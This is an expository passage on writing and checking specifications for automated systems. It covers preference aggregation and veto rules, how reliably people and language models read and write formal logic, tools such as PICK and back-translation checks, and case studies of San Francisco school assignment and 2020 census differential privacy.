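ARIA's project on aggregating safety preferences, led by Markus Brill, has produced perhaps the most relevant results. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options society should consent to, possibly all or none, rather than which option should win. This suits specifications, which also separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour without picking the best. The paper gives three reasons for withholding consent: too few people accept the option, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option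 exists.

To protect minorities, they adapt an idea of Hervé Moulin's, the proportional veto, which gives a group the power to block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), researchers have already applied Moulin's idea to the siting of wind farms and the management of spent nuclear fuel. In the new version, a group S of the n voters blocks an option if nobody in the group accepts it and

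(share of options that everyone in S prefers to it) > 1 − |S|/n,

where |S| is the size of the group. If a quarter of the voters agree on which two of ten options are worst and accept neither, they can block both, since they all prefer at least eight options to each. A group with the same number of members who dislike different things can't block anything this way.

On its own, this rule lets through options that hardly anyone accepts. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a variant that divides |S| by the number of people who accept the option, instead of by n. Under this variant, an option passes only if at least half the voters accept it, and a united minority of 20% can block about a quarter of the options.

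They tested the rules on five datasets. Simple majority approval sometimes let through at least one option that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. This happened in 50 of 319 cases where people judged AI answers to ethical questions, in 37 of 60 cases about who should get a kidney, and in none of the nine political elections. The proposed variant never let such an option through, but the mathematics guarantees that, so the informative result is how often simple majority approval fails by this standard.

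Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views truthfully, and their data come from simulations, surveys and elections, not from anyone writing a formal specification. Whoever writes the list of options can also dilute the veto, because it covers a share of that list. If someone adds ten absurd options to the original ten, the quarter of voters who could block their two worst options use up their veto on the absurd ones. They can no longer block the original two because they prefer only eight or nine of the twenty options to either of them, which is too few.

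### Minorities and manipulation

Averaging people's preferences is often no gentler on minorities than a vote, even though everyone has some influence on the result. Feffer (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, summarises work with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton that shows this. They examined a proposal to estimate each person's weights for factors in a driving dilemma, such as the ages of those at risk, and average them into one model for autonomous vehicles.

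Suppose 70% of people have the weights w, and the other 30% have exactly the opposite weights, −w. The average is

0.7w + 0.3(−w) = 0.4w,

which ranks every pair of options just as the majority does. The minority has 30% of the influence on the numbers and gets its way in none of the decisions. When the groups disagree less sharply the minority does better, but Feffer and colleagues prove that it still gets less than its proportional share. If people misreport their weights, the majority can sometimes cancel out the minority's influence altogether. This requires a large enough majority and views that are not too far apart.

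The alternatives Feffer considers also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight separately stops individuals from gaining by misreporting, but not groups. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie, but few people would want a stranger's opinions to determine how every car behaves. The food charity's method, in which each person's model votes separately, avoids averaging the weights, but a large enough majority can still outvote everyone else.

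Another option is to give more votes to people with more at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, on a yes-or-no question, weighting votes in proportion to stakes maximises people's total satisfaction. This would give Mrs Ahmed more votes than her nephew, which seems right, but someone has to measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate theirs. Treating "the residents" as one voter is also a problem, because residents disagree with each other. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that people's safety judgments about language models contradict each other, and that the usual ways of combining them erase differences between people who belong to several demographic groups at once.

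False votes are only one way to manipulate a decision. Every system that aggregates people's values depends on choices about who counts, how to find out what they value, and how to combine the answers. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, distinguishes these three choices and shows that all of them are open to abuse. In Baum's extreme example, an actor kills everyone with different values, so an AI system that follows the values of the living will follow the killer's.

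A care-home manager could influence the result by milder methods. They could hold the meeting when residents with dementia are asleep. They could slant the question by asking either "Do you want the robot to respect your privacy?" or "Do you want to lie on the bathroom floor until someone hears you?" They could also divide the voters into groups that favor the result they want. If four of nine people support a clause, and the manager forms three groups of three with two supporters in each of two groups, the clause wins two groups to one.

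Baum argues that designers can't make these choices by consulting society's combined values, because the choices determine what the combined values are. Bachmann and colleagues want people to set at least the weights democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts. Baum is right that this only moves the problem to whoever appoints the council. A council may still help in practice, because if it fixes the voters, the questions and the method before anyone knows how people will vote, it has much less opportunity to rig the result than a manager who decides afterwards.

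### Recording a dissent

Every method in this section overrides somebody some of the time, and a formula contains no trace of it. A robot with a 60-second wait looks the same whether everyone wanted 60 seconds or seven people out of fifteen objected. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety constraint rules out, who defined it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. For the care home, an entry next to the clause could read as follows:

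- Adopted: a wait of 60 seconds.
- Method: the median of 15 answers, chosen before the meeting.
- Overruled: five relatives, who wanted 15 seconds, and two nurses, who wanted 30.
- Their reason: a resident who can't speak may be badly hurt.
- Review: after six months, or after any fall in which the wait made an injury worse.

Dong and colleagues' method supplies part of such a record automatically. For each option it excludes, it can identify a group whose objection was enough to block that option. When an option passes despite objections, no such group exists, so someone has to record who objected. But Dong and colleagues can also calculate how much veto power everyone would have needed for some group to block the option. A figure of 1.1 means about 10% more would have been enough, and a figure of 3 means the objectors weren't close to blocking it.

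The overruled demand should also be recorded as a formula, so that software can check it while the robot is in use. The robot doesn't have to follow the relatives' rule, but a monitor can log every fall in which that rule would have called a nurse sooner, and the nurse can note whether the extra 45 seconds did any harm. Both sides can then use the log at the review as evidence that nobody had at the first meeting. It would support the residents, for example, if it showed that most people who stayed silent for 15 seconds got up by themselves.

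## Checking that the formula says what its authors meant

Once the care home has decided on a wait of 60 seconds, someone turns the decision into a formula, and the people who made the decision should check that the formula matches it. Experiments suggest that most people, including many who have studied logic, are bad at checking a formula by reading it.

### How well people read formulas

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on rules in signal temporal logic, a kind of temporal logic that can also refer to measured quantities such as speed. Some were volunteers from the general public and others worked in formal methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 cases. Each case showed the starting position in a game of capture the flag, played by robots on a grid, and a set of rules for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules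 would win the game for blue. The correct answer was no if no plan could obey the rules, or if some plan could obey them and still let blue lose.

On average, participants got 45% of the cases right. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but neither it nor the trees made them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. People struggled to work out everything that the rules allowed, which they still have to do when reading an English translation.

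People were also too ready to approve. They usually recognised rules that guaranteed a win, but when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Approving a faulty rule is the most dangerous mistake when checking a safety specification, and the law students in Paris who certified a tax rule with an error in it made a similar mistake.

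People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with the subject were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is a problem because an organisation that wants a formula approved will probably ask someone like them.

The participants were new to the game and lost only a 67-cent bonus if they approved a bad rule. An engineer who has worked on one system for years may well do better, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figures carry over to real robots. But the rules were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and there is little evidence that people can interpret formal specifications. Among 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such specifications interpretable, Siu and colleagues found none that had tested this on anyone but its authors.

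In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether training helps. They used active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. One group had no active learning, another had it, and a third had it with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier experiment, but the groups did not differ significantly, so the teaching doesn't explain the higher figure.

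Writing formulas seems to be even harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining temporal logic to an audience that knew some, and the audience didn't notice. In four rounds, they asked 158 students of applied logic and 29 researchers to translate formulas into English, translate English into formulas, and judge whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Both groups made mistakes in all three tasks, most often when writing formulas.

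One common misconception is that a rule applies at all times even if nobody has written the G for "at every moment from now on". Without it, the care-home robot's original calling rule becomes:

- fall → F≤30 call

This covers only a fall at the moment the robot starts up. If Mrs Ahmed falls an hour later and nobody comes, the robot has still obeyed the rule. Someone who believes the G is implied will read the formula and approve it.

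### Judging cases instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues suggested giving people several specifications to choose from, and showing examples of what each one allows. A tool called PICK does both. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe how it works. A person explains in ordinary language what they want, and a language model proposes several formulas, usually about four. For two formulas A and B, the software then searches for a case that satisfies

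A ∧ ¬B,

which means that A allows it and B doesn't. The person accepts or rejects the case, or says they are unsure, without having to read either formula. If they accept a case, every formula that forbids it gets a strike. If they reject it, every formula that allows it gets a strike. Two strikes eliminate a formula.

In one of the paper's examples, someone wants a pattern that recognises Unix file paths, such as /a/a for a file or folder called "a" inside a folder called "a". The model proposes four patterns, and the person judges four pieces of text.

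| Text | Person's answer | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | Allows it | Forbids it: strike 1 | Forbids it: strike 1 | Allows it |
| ../a/ | Accept | Forbids it: strike 1 | Allows it | Forbids it: strike 2, out | Allows it |
| /a | Accept | Allows it | Forbids it: strike 2, out | | Allows it |
| // | Reject | Allows it: strike 2, out | | | Forbids it |

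Pattern 4 survives. A surviving formula must also allow at least one case the person accepted, so it can't be selected merely because the person rejected everything else. Prasad and colleagues first tried one strike, but a single mistake often eliminated every candidate, so they settled on two.

Sometimes the person's answers rule out every candidate formula, either because the model never proposed a suitable one or because the person made mistakes or hadn't decided what they wanted. They can then reword the description, and PICK applies their earlier answers to the new candidates. Ending without a formula is annoying, but it is better than deploying whichever one the model listed first.

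Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on text patterns, access rules (who may read or change a document), and temporal logic. For the first two languages, a control group chose from the list of candidates. Everyone else judged cases, with or without the list in view. Each figure below is the share of 50 people who reached the right answer.

| Problem | Chose from the list | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
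|---|---|---|---|
| Text: words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Text: times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Text: valid dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Text: names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access: financial and legal documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access: a teacher's gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access: servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People using PICK did better than the control group on every problem, though with groups of this size the differences for variable names and for servers could be due to chance. In the dates problem, none of the candidates was correct, so the right answer was to reject them all, but most of the control group picked one. Of the 13 people in the control group who regularly worked with text patterns, none solved both the dates problem and the problem about words with a "b". Whether the list was visible made no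 significant difference.

For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues had no control group, so they reused three problems from earlier studies. In those studies, people trained in temporal logic wrote formulas and got 43% and 44% of them right. People using PICK, who were not assumed to know temporal logic, got 56% right. The comparison favours PICK, because its users only had to recognise acceptable cases and the candidates always included a correct formula. PICK users were also clearly ahead on only one of the three problems. Still, the result shows that people can select the right formula without being able to read it, as long as someone or something has proposed it.

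That would be very useful to the care home, but nobody has tested PICK on people like Mrs Ahmed or her nurse. Prasad and colleagues screened out anyone without programming experience and, for access rules and temporal logic, anyone unfamiliar with Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Participants judged cases against a description the researchers had written, so the study measured how well they understood someone else's intention. A nurse would know her own intention better, or at least notice sooner if she hadn't formed one.

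Between 16% and 42% of PICK's users still got each text or access problem wrong. In the access study, however, PICK's users were two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with no policy. Members of the control group who went wrong usually chose a policy that was nearly right, which is a much harder mistake to notice than a missing policy.

PICK also takes time. People who found the right temporal logic formula typically judged 8 to 16 cases. At 14 cases per rule, checking the 233 rules in the SLEEC case studies this way would take more than 3,000 judgements. It makes sense to save the method for rules where a misunderstanding would be serious.

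### Language models as translators

PICK relies on a language model to propose the formulas. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses that name for the general task of turning what someone informally wants into specifications that software can check. Lahiri argues that this task will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or just more plentiful. The specifications range from a few examples of correct output to a complete description from which a tool generates the program.

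Suppose someone asks a model to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of the 2, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once. Even a better model couldn't tell from the request alone which answer is correct. Lahiri's central point is that only the user can say whether a specification is right. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, therefore shows users examples on which the candidate programs give different results. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

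Checking that a translation is well formed is much easier than checking its meaning, because software can do it. But a well-formed formula can still mean something different from the original statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by having AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could test its translations in Lean and correct them, produced valid Lean for 87% of the statements. Two AI judges accepted only 58% as faithful to the original, and human reviewers agreed with most of their rejections.

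One rejected translation was of a textbook statement that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version reads almost the same, but it is false because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The reviewer who gave it 10 had presumably read the formula correctly but not known about the convention.

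Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote valid Lean for 94% and 96% of the statements on the first attempt, without tools. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own first attempts. Most of the remaining gap between valid and accepted translations comes from wrong rejections by GPT-5.2. When newer models reviewed the 54 translations it had rejected, they found only four real errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, for textbook mathematics, the gap between well-formed and correct translations seems to have nearly closed.

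Software requirements are harder, partly because a bug report usually leaves out a lot, while a textbook states its theorem in full. Ma and colleagues audited the specifications Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for 242 larger software problems, and only 31% to 49% passed, depending on the proof tool. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models as recent as GPT-5.5 did poorly on C programs.

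The same paper tried generating a specification and attempting a proof to judge whether a program met its requirements. The best version of this method scored 27% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, while a method that used no formal specifications scored 79%. Some of the failures were syntax errors, but the paper concludes that the deeper problem is specifications that don't capture the requirement.

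*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) finds that current models translate requirements into temporal logic accurately enough to be useful in practice. But the models often reversed the "if–then" in one requirement, and the requirements that people had rated as hard weren't always the ones the models got wrong, so a reviewer can't safely check only the formulas that look difficult. A reversed "if–then" is also easy to miss, as with the parental-leave policy in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks.

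Tools that repair a model's grammar can make its errors of meaning harder to notice. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages, the number of valid translations rose from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127. But the number of valid translations that the judges did not accept also rose, from 9 to 76. Lean had been rejecting most of the bad translations, but once the model could use the error messages, more of them passed and someone had to find them among the good ones.

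### Checks to run before anyone reads the formula

Some faults can be found without human judgement, so it makes sense to look for them first. A vacuity test checks whether the specification rules anything out. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives the example of an AI translation that defined a term from number theory as "True", which Lean accepts. Conditions on the input can also make a specification vacuous. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) shows that a contract can score perfectly on its rules for outputs while excluding every input the program is supposed to handle.

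To test the robot's calling rule for vacuity, one can replace the call with something impossible:

- G (fall → false)

This formula is true only in a world where nobody ever falls. If a tool can still prove it, the world model contains no falls, so the proof of the original rule was worthless.

In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) show how much such tests can matter. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems with many interacting parts. Of 300 attempts, 30 passed an automatic check of every state the system could reach. In nine of the 30, the system never left its starting state. In another nine, the check covered only whether the variables held the right kind of value. Excluding those 18 leaves 12 and lowers the pass rate from 10% to 4%.

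Bisharat and colleagues also report a stricter figure of 1.7%, but it is hard to interpret. They replaced each checked rule with one that is always true, and counted a pass as meaningful only if the system then failed. But weakening a rule that a system already obeys shouldn't normally make it fail. The test for the robot is informative because it makes the rule stricter instead.

### Trying to get a wrong answer past the specification

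Next, one can test the specification on answers already known to be right or wrong. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

If the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right result is 2, 3. The specification accepts this, as it should. Now alter the result in four ways:

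| Altered result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification catches two of the four mistakes. It requires every element in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require every element shared by the lists to be in the result. The correction changes "if" to "if and only if", which requires both. Automatic tests of this kind found the fault that the experts had missed, before anyone had written a program.

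Testing a specification against right answers is as useful as testing it against wrong ones, because right answers expose a specification that forbids correct behaviour. One example from the official standard could have exposed the wrong constant in libcrux's specification. However, a single example is rarely enough. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), 61% of the specifications by Gemini 3 Pro Preview handled the first test case correctly, but only 28% handled all of them.

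When a program exists, testers can alter it instead of its output, a method called mutation testing. Fonseca and colleagues used this method when they disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests.

The alterations should resemble mistakes that people or AI models really make, and choosing them takes some knowledge of the field. An altered program that passes doesn't always reveal a fault in the specification, and IronFleet's developers argued that theirs didn't. Mutation testing finds where the specification leaves a choice open, but the author still has to say whether that was intended.

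### Comparing two descriptions in English

An author who can't read the formula can ask for a translation back into English. The translator shouldn't know what the formula was supposed to mean, since anyone who has just read "sort this list" will tend to see sorting in the formula. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which one language model describes the formula without seeing the requirement, and another compares that description with the requirement.

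In one example, a program should remove the first element of a list. The formula keeps everything from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. Someone expecting an element to be removed from one end could easily approve it. The blind translation says that the result contains all elements except the last, which makes the mismatch obvious.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on correct Dafny contracts and on 182 defective pairs, in which they or earlier researchers had put an error in either the contract or the requirement.

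All 182 incorrect contracts still passed formal verification. The tool caught about 94% of them and wrongly flagged about 8% of the correct ones. It did slightly worse when the translating model was shown the requirement, or when the comparing model was shown the formula.

Back-translation is good at finding a formula that differs from its requirement, because the reader only has to notice that two English sentences disagree. English didn't help people in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they had to foresee everything that a set of rules allowed. Back-translation won't reveal that the requirement itself has terrible consequences in a situation nobody has imagined.

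### Reviewing counterexamples

Concrete cases can help people check whether a formula says what they meant. When a tool fails to prove that a system meets its specification, it can often produce a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the system breaks a rule. The rule itself may be wrong, though engineers naturally take the counterexample as a sign of a fault in the system.

Suppose the care home's decision has become this formula:

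- G (fall → G≤60 ¬call)

The tool reports a violation in which Mrs Ahmed falls and shouts for help five seconds later. The robot calls a nurse at once, 55 seconds earlier than the formula allows. An engineer working alone might change the robot so that it ignores her for the rest of the minute, and the proof would then succeed. But anyone who was at the meeting would say the robot was right to call. They wanted to give residents time to decline help, and nobody thought to mention a resident who asks for it.

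Whoever reviews a counterexample needs the authority to change the specification as well as the program, or quick access to someone who has it. They should also see some cases that the specification allows, because a rule that is too weak won't produce a counterexample. For example, the tool could show them a night when the robot obeys every rule and Mrs Ahmed still lies on the floor until morning.

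The verdicts are worth keeping. TiCoder's approved examples stay with the program as tests, and PICK reuses a person's earlier answers when the description changes. If the care home later shortens the wait to 45 seconds, software can run the new formula on every case that residents and staff have already judged, so they need to review only the cases whose outcome has changed.

### Whose intention the formula matches

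All these checks depend on the cases and descriptions used in them. PICK looks for cases on which its candidate formulas differ. If all the formulas overlook head injuries, as the nurse's rules did, PICK may never show anyone a case that involves one. A blind translation will also match the requirement if both have the same gap.

They also depend on who answers. In the file-path example, the person rejected "//", which eliminated Pattern 1. But most Unix systems accept "//" as a path to the top-level folder, and someone who knew this could have accepted it, which would have kept both Patterns 1 and 4 in contention. PICK worked as intended in the example, because it found the pattern that matched what the person wanted, but it could not check whether someone else should have been answering.

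With the care-home robot, the difference would matter more. A nurse might reject every case in which a resident lies on the floor for a minute, while Mrs Ahmed might accept some of them because she wants the chance to get up by herself. The tool could lead them to different formulas, each faithfully recording what one person meant. If both judged the same cases separately, their answers would at least show where they disagree, but somebody would first have to decide to ask Mrs Ahmed.

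## Systems that met their specification and failed the people they served

A formula can match its authors' intention exactly and still lead to something nobody wanted. In five well-known cases, a system more or less met its specification, and people suffered or complained anyway. Only two came with a mathematical proof, and neither was an AI system. In two others, regulators had certified an aircraft as meeting written requirements. The fifth, a driverless car, had neither a proof nor a comparable certificate.

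The specifications failed people in four ways, and most of the cases involve more than one. Some specifications relied on a false assumption about the world, as with the lift, whose brake was worn. Some had the system satisfy or maximise one quantity when people needed something else. Others were written with little or no say from someone who would have objected. Others were too narrow and left out the part that did harm, as when the benefits tool's specification ended at the flag.

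| Case | Shown beforehand | Who wrote the specification | Absent or hardly heard | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco school places | Theorems about the algorithm | School board and volunteer economists | Families with little time or no car | Wrong quantity, false assumption, missing party |
| Privacy in the 2020 US census | Theorem about the added noise | Census Bureau executives | Most people who filled in the form | Wrong quantity, missing party, tight boundary |
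| Airbus A320 at Warsaw | Conformity with requirements | Airbus, under aviation rules | Nobody obvious | False assumption |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Conformity with requirements | Boeing, under aviation rules | Airline pilots | False assumption, missing party, tight boundary |
| Cruise driverless car | Neither | Cruise | Pedestrians | Tight boundary, false assumption, missing party |

### School places in San Francisco

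In 2011 San Francisco began assigning children to schools with a system that five economists had helped design. They worked for free, and one of them, Roth, names the group in *San Francisco school choice goes in* (2010). Families rank as many schools as they like. The school board decides who has priority, for example younger siblings of current pupils or children from areas with low test scores, and lottery numbers break ties. The economists promised that no family could gain by misstating its preferences and that no places would go to waste, neither of which was true of the old system.

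The board approved an algorithm called top trading cycles. Suppose three schools, East, West and South, have one place each, and each holds its own lottery. Three children apply, and none has priority at any school. Ana's first choice is West and her second is East. Ben and Cleo both want East first and West second. Nobody wants South. East's lottery puts Ana first, then Cleo, then Ben. West's lottery puts Ben first, then Ana, then Cleo.

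An arrow runs from each child to their favourite school, and from each school to the child with the best number there. Here the arrows form a loop from Ana to West, West to Ben, Ben to East, and East back to Ana. Each child in a loop gets the school their arrow leads to, so Ana goes to West and Ben to East. The algorithm then repeats with whoever is left, in this case Cleo, who gets South.

Lying would not have helped Cleo. The loop that used up East and West didn't include her, so it would have formed whatever she wrote. The same is true for any child, because she can't get into the schools that fill before her turn, and she gets her favourite among the rest. The result is also efficient, meaning no exchange of places could help one child without hurting another.

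These theorems concern an algorithm on paper, and nobody seems to have proved that the district's software implemented it. The economists had planned to write the software and help monitor the results, but the district worried about sharing confidential data and decided to do the work itself. Roth warned that the promised properties would depend on careful programming. Sources also disagree about which algorithm the district used. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) describes a variant of top trading cycles, while *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the district has used a different algorithm, deferred acceptance, since 2014. The 2023 paper is probably right, because the district's own experts helped with it.

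The difference would matter to Ana and Ben. Under deferred acceptance, each child applies to their favourite school, which provisionally keeps the applicant with the best number. A rejected child applies to the next school on their list and can displace someone there. Ben loses East to Cleo and takes West from Ana, who then takes East from Cleo. Ana ends up at East and Ben at West, each wanting the other's place, and Cleo still gets South. Honest ranking is safe here too, but the result isn't efficient. The argument for deferred acceptance is that it never gives anyone grounds for the complaint Cleo can make under top trading cycles, that Ben got into East with a worse number than hers. Economists can't prove which complaint matters more, only which one each algorithm rules out.

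The San Francisco district's first goal was to "reverse the trend of racial isolation", but by 2018 segregation had increased. This was the main disappointment, and it had little to do with either theorem. The board voted to replace the system in December 2018.

Both algorithms are designed to satisfy families' rankings, and in San Francisco those rankings differ by race and income. Suppose 100 children from one group all rank one school first, and 100 from another group all rank a different school first. If each school has 100 places, every child gets their first choice and the schools are completely segregated. This is a perfect result by the algorithm's measure, but that measure is the wrong one for a board that wants integration.

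By that measure, the children the district most wanted to help were doing very well. Robertson and colleagues report that in 2017, 96% of kindergarten applicants with priority because of low local test scores got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. But in the schools those applicants went to, an average of 45% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57% in the other children's schools. The priority probably still helped, since the figure for their neighbourhood schools was about 32%.

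The theorem about honest ranking also assumes that families know how they rank the schools. Parents had 72 elementary schools to consider, and one said that touring them was like a full-time job. Another had no car, and a district counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill for her kindergartner, who had special needs. The theorem was useful only to parents who had heard of it and believed it, and none of the 13 parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. One had heard from other parents that listing only two schools would improve the odds, which is bad advice, because the district decides where to send a child who gets none of the listed schools.

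Robertson and colleagues suggest that long lists are a sign of strategic behaviour, and that the better-off families may have been gaming the system. Families with the test-score priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, and the others ranked 11.6. But under both algorithms it makes sense to list every acceptable school, and families with a 96% chance of their first choice have little reason to list many more. Robertson and colleagues admit that confidence could explain the difference, and that their sample has too few poor, Black and Hispanic families. Every household that completed their survey included someone with a degree, so the study largely omits the families whose absence from the design mattered most.

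The economists have a reasonable defence, because they supplied a way to combine rankings and priorities, and the board chose the priorities. Parag Pathak, one of the five, argues that choice also puts pressure on unpopular schools to improve and shows the district which schools are in demand. Robertson and colleagues answer that parents often judge schools by reputation and stereotype, and that unpopular schools lack the money to compete. Pathak has also written that the early theory overlooked or oversimplified some practically important problems.

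A parent without a car could easily have told the designers about the hills, so it isn't hindsight to say they should have asked one. Having someone else write the specification would have been less likely to prevent segregation, because the board already wanted integration and had written it into its policy. Someone could have tested the algorithm on old applications, since San Francisco had used some form of school choice for decades. Families had reasons to misstate their preferences under the old system, so the forecast would have been rough, but it would probably have been good enough to show that the theorems didn't guarantee integration.

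Replacing the system has taken longer than designing it. In 2020 the board adopted a plan to let families choose schools within zones and to have the algorithm also promote a mixture of pupils at each school. SFUSD's *Elementary Student Assignment Policy* (2025) announced that the plan would not be in place for 2026–27. In March 2026, SFUSD (2026) reported the old system's most predictable results on record, with 69% of students entering kindergarten, sixth or ninth grade getting their first choice. In October the board still voted to replace it, this time with a system that guarantees places near home. SFUSD (2026) says families found the old process complicated and unpredictable. The final vote is due in April 2027, and the new system is meant to start in 2028–29.

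San Francisco's neighbourhoods are segregated too. In 2017 about three-quarters of the children with the test-score priority went to schools outside the areas that qualified for it. Some families like theirs may lose that option. The district plans to invest first in the most underserved neighbourhoods, which would help if the money arrives.

### Privacy in the 2020 census

People still disagree about whether the privacy system used for the 2020 US census failed. US law makes individual census answers confidential, but someone with enough computing power can combine published tables with other data and work out who gave some of the answers. The Census Bureau therefore adopted differential privacy, which adds random errors, called noise, to the figures. This puts a proven limit on how much the published figures can reveal about any one person.

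Let D and D′ be two sets of census records that differ only in one person's answers, and let M be the procedure that turns records into published figures. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

If ε is small, the published figures are almost as likely whatever that person answered. (The Bureau used a variant in which the bound can fail with a tiny probability.)

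People call ε the privacy-loss budget because all the published figures share it. In the simplest version, with a total budget of 1, a count that gets a share s of the budget is off by 1/s people on average. If the Bureau uses the whole budget on a single count, the average error is one person. If 100 counts share it equally, each is off by 100 people on average. An error of that size hardly matters for Chicago, but it would make the figure for a village of 80 useless.

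No theorem can choose ε, so someone has to. In *New DAS Phase*, the Census Bureau gave this job to a committee made up only of senior career executives. The Bureau then published trial versions, made from 2010 data, and asked for comments. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, users found significant distortions in figures for small areas and for race and ethnicity. The Bureau raised ε twice. Its *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives the values for the trial versions, and its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021) gives the final ones. The last column here is e^ε for the data on people.

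| Version | ε for people | ε for housing units | Total | Largest factor for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial data | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 55 |
| April 2021 trial data | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 30,000 |
| Final choice, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | about 28 million |

Suppose a snoop thinks the odds are 1 to 1,000 that a certain woman gave a certain answer about her ethnicity. With the earlier budget, the published figures could raise the odds to at most 55 to 1,000, or about 5%. With the final budget, the limit is 28,000 to 1, or near certainty. The proof is equally valid in both cases. In June 2021 the demographer Steven Ruggles, who had earlier complained about accuracy, told reporters that the new ε was too high to protect privacy much, according to the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*. His judgment may be too harsh, because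 the bound describes the worst case, in which an attacker exploits every figure perfectly. Real attackers would probably learn far less, but the theorem doesn't show how much less.

The Bureau also had to define accuracy, and it based its target on what the Justice Department needed for drawing electoral districts and enforcing voting rights. In any area with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. This may be the right measure for electoral districts, but it is the wrong one for other users. A town would still meet the target if the noise counted every member of a 4% minority in the largest group, and the target doesn't cover places with fewer than 500 people.

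The Bureau added no noise to each state's total population, because that determines how many seats the state has in Congress. It also added none to the number of housing units in each block. After the 2010 census it had published exact block populations too, and some users wanted these back. Alabama sued to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data altogether, but didn't succeed.

Exact counts also weaken privacy. If one person's record is removed, the state's total falls by one, and anyone can tell the two sets of records apart. No value of ε covers this, so the Bureau left the exact counts out of its calculation, and the guarantee applies only to what those counts don't already reveal. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the method's effects on redistricting, describes the method's overall privacy guarantees as poorly understood.

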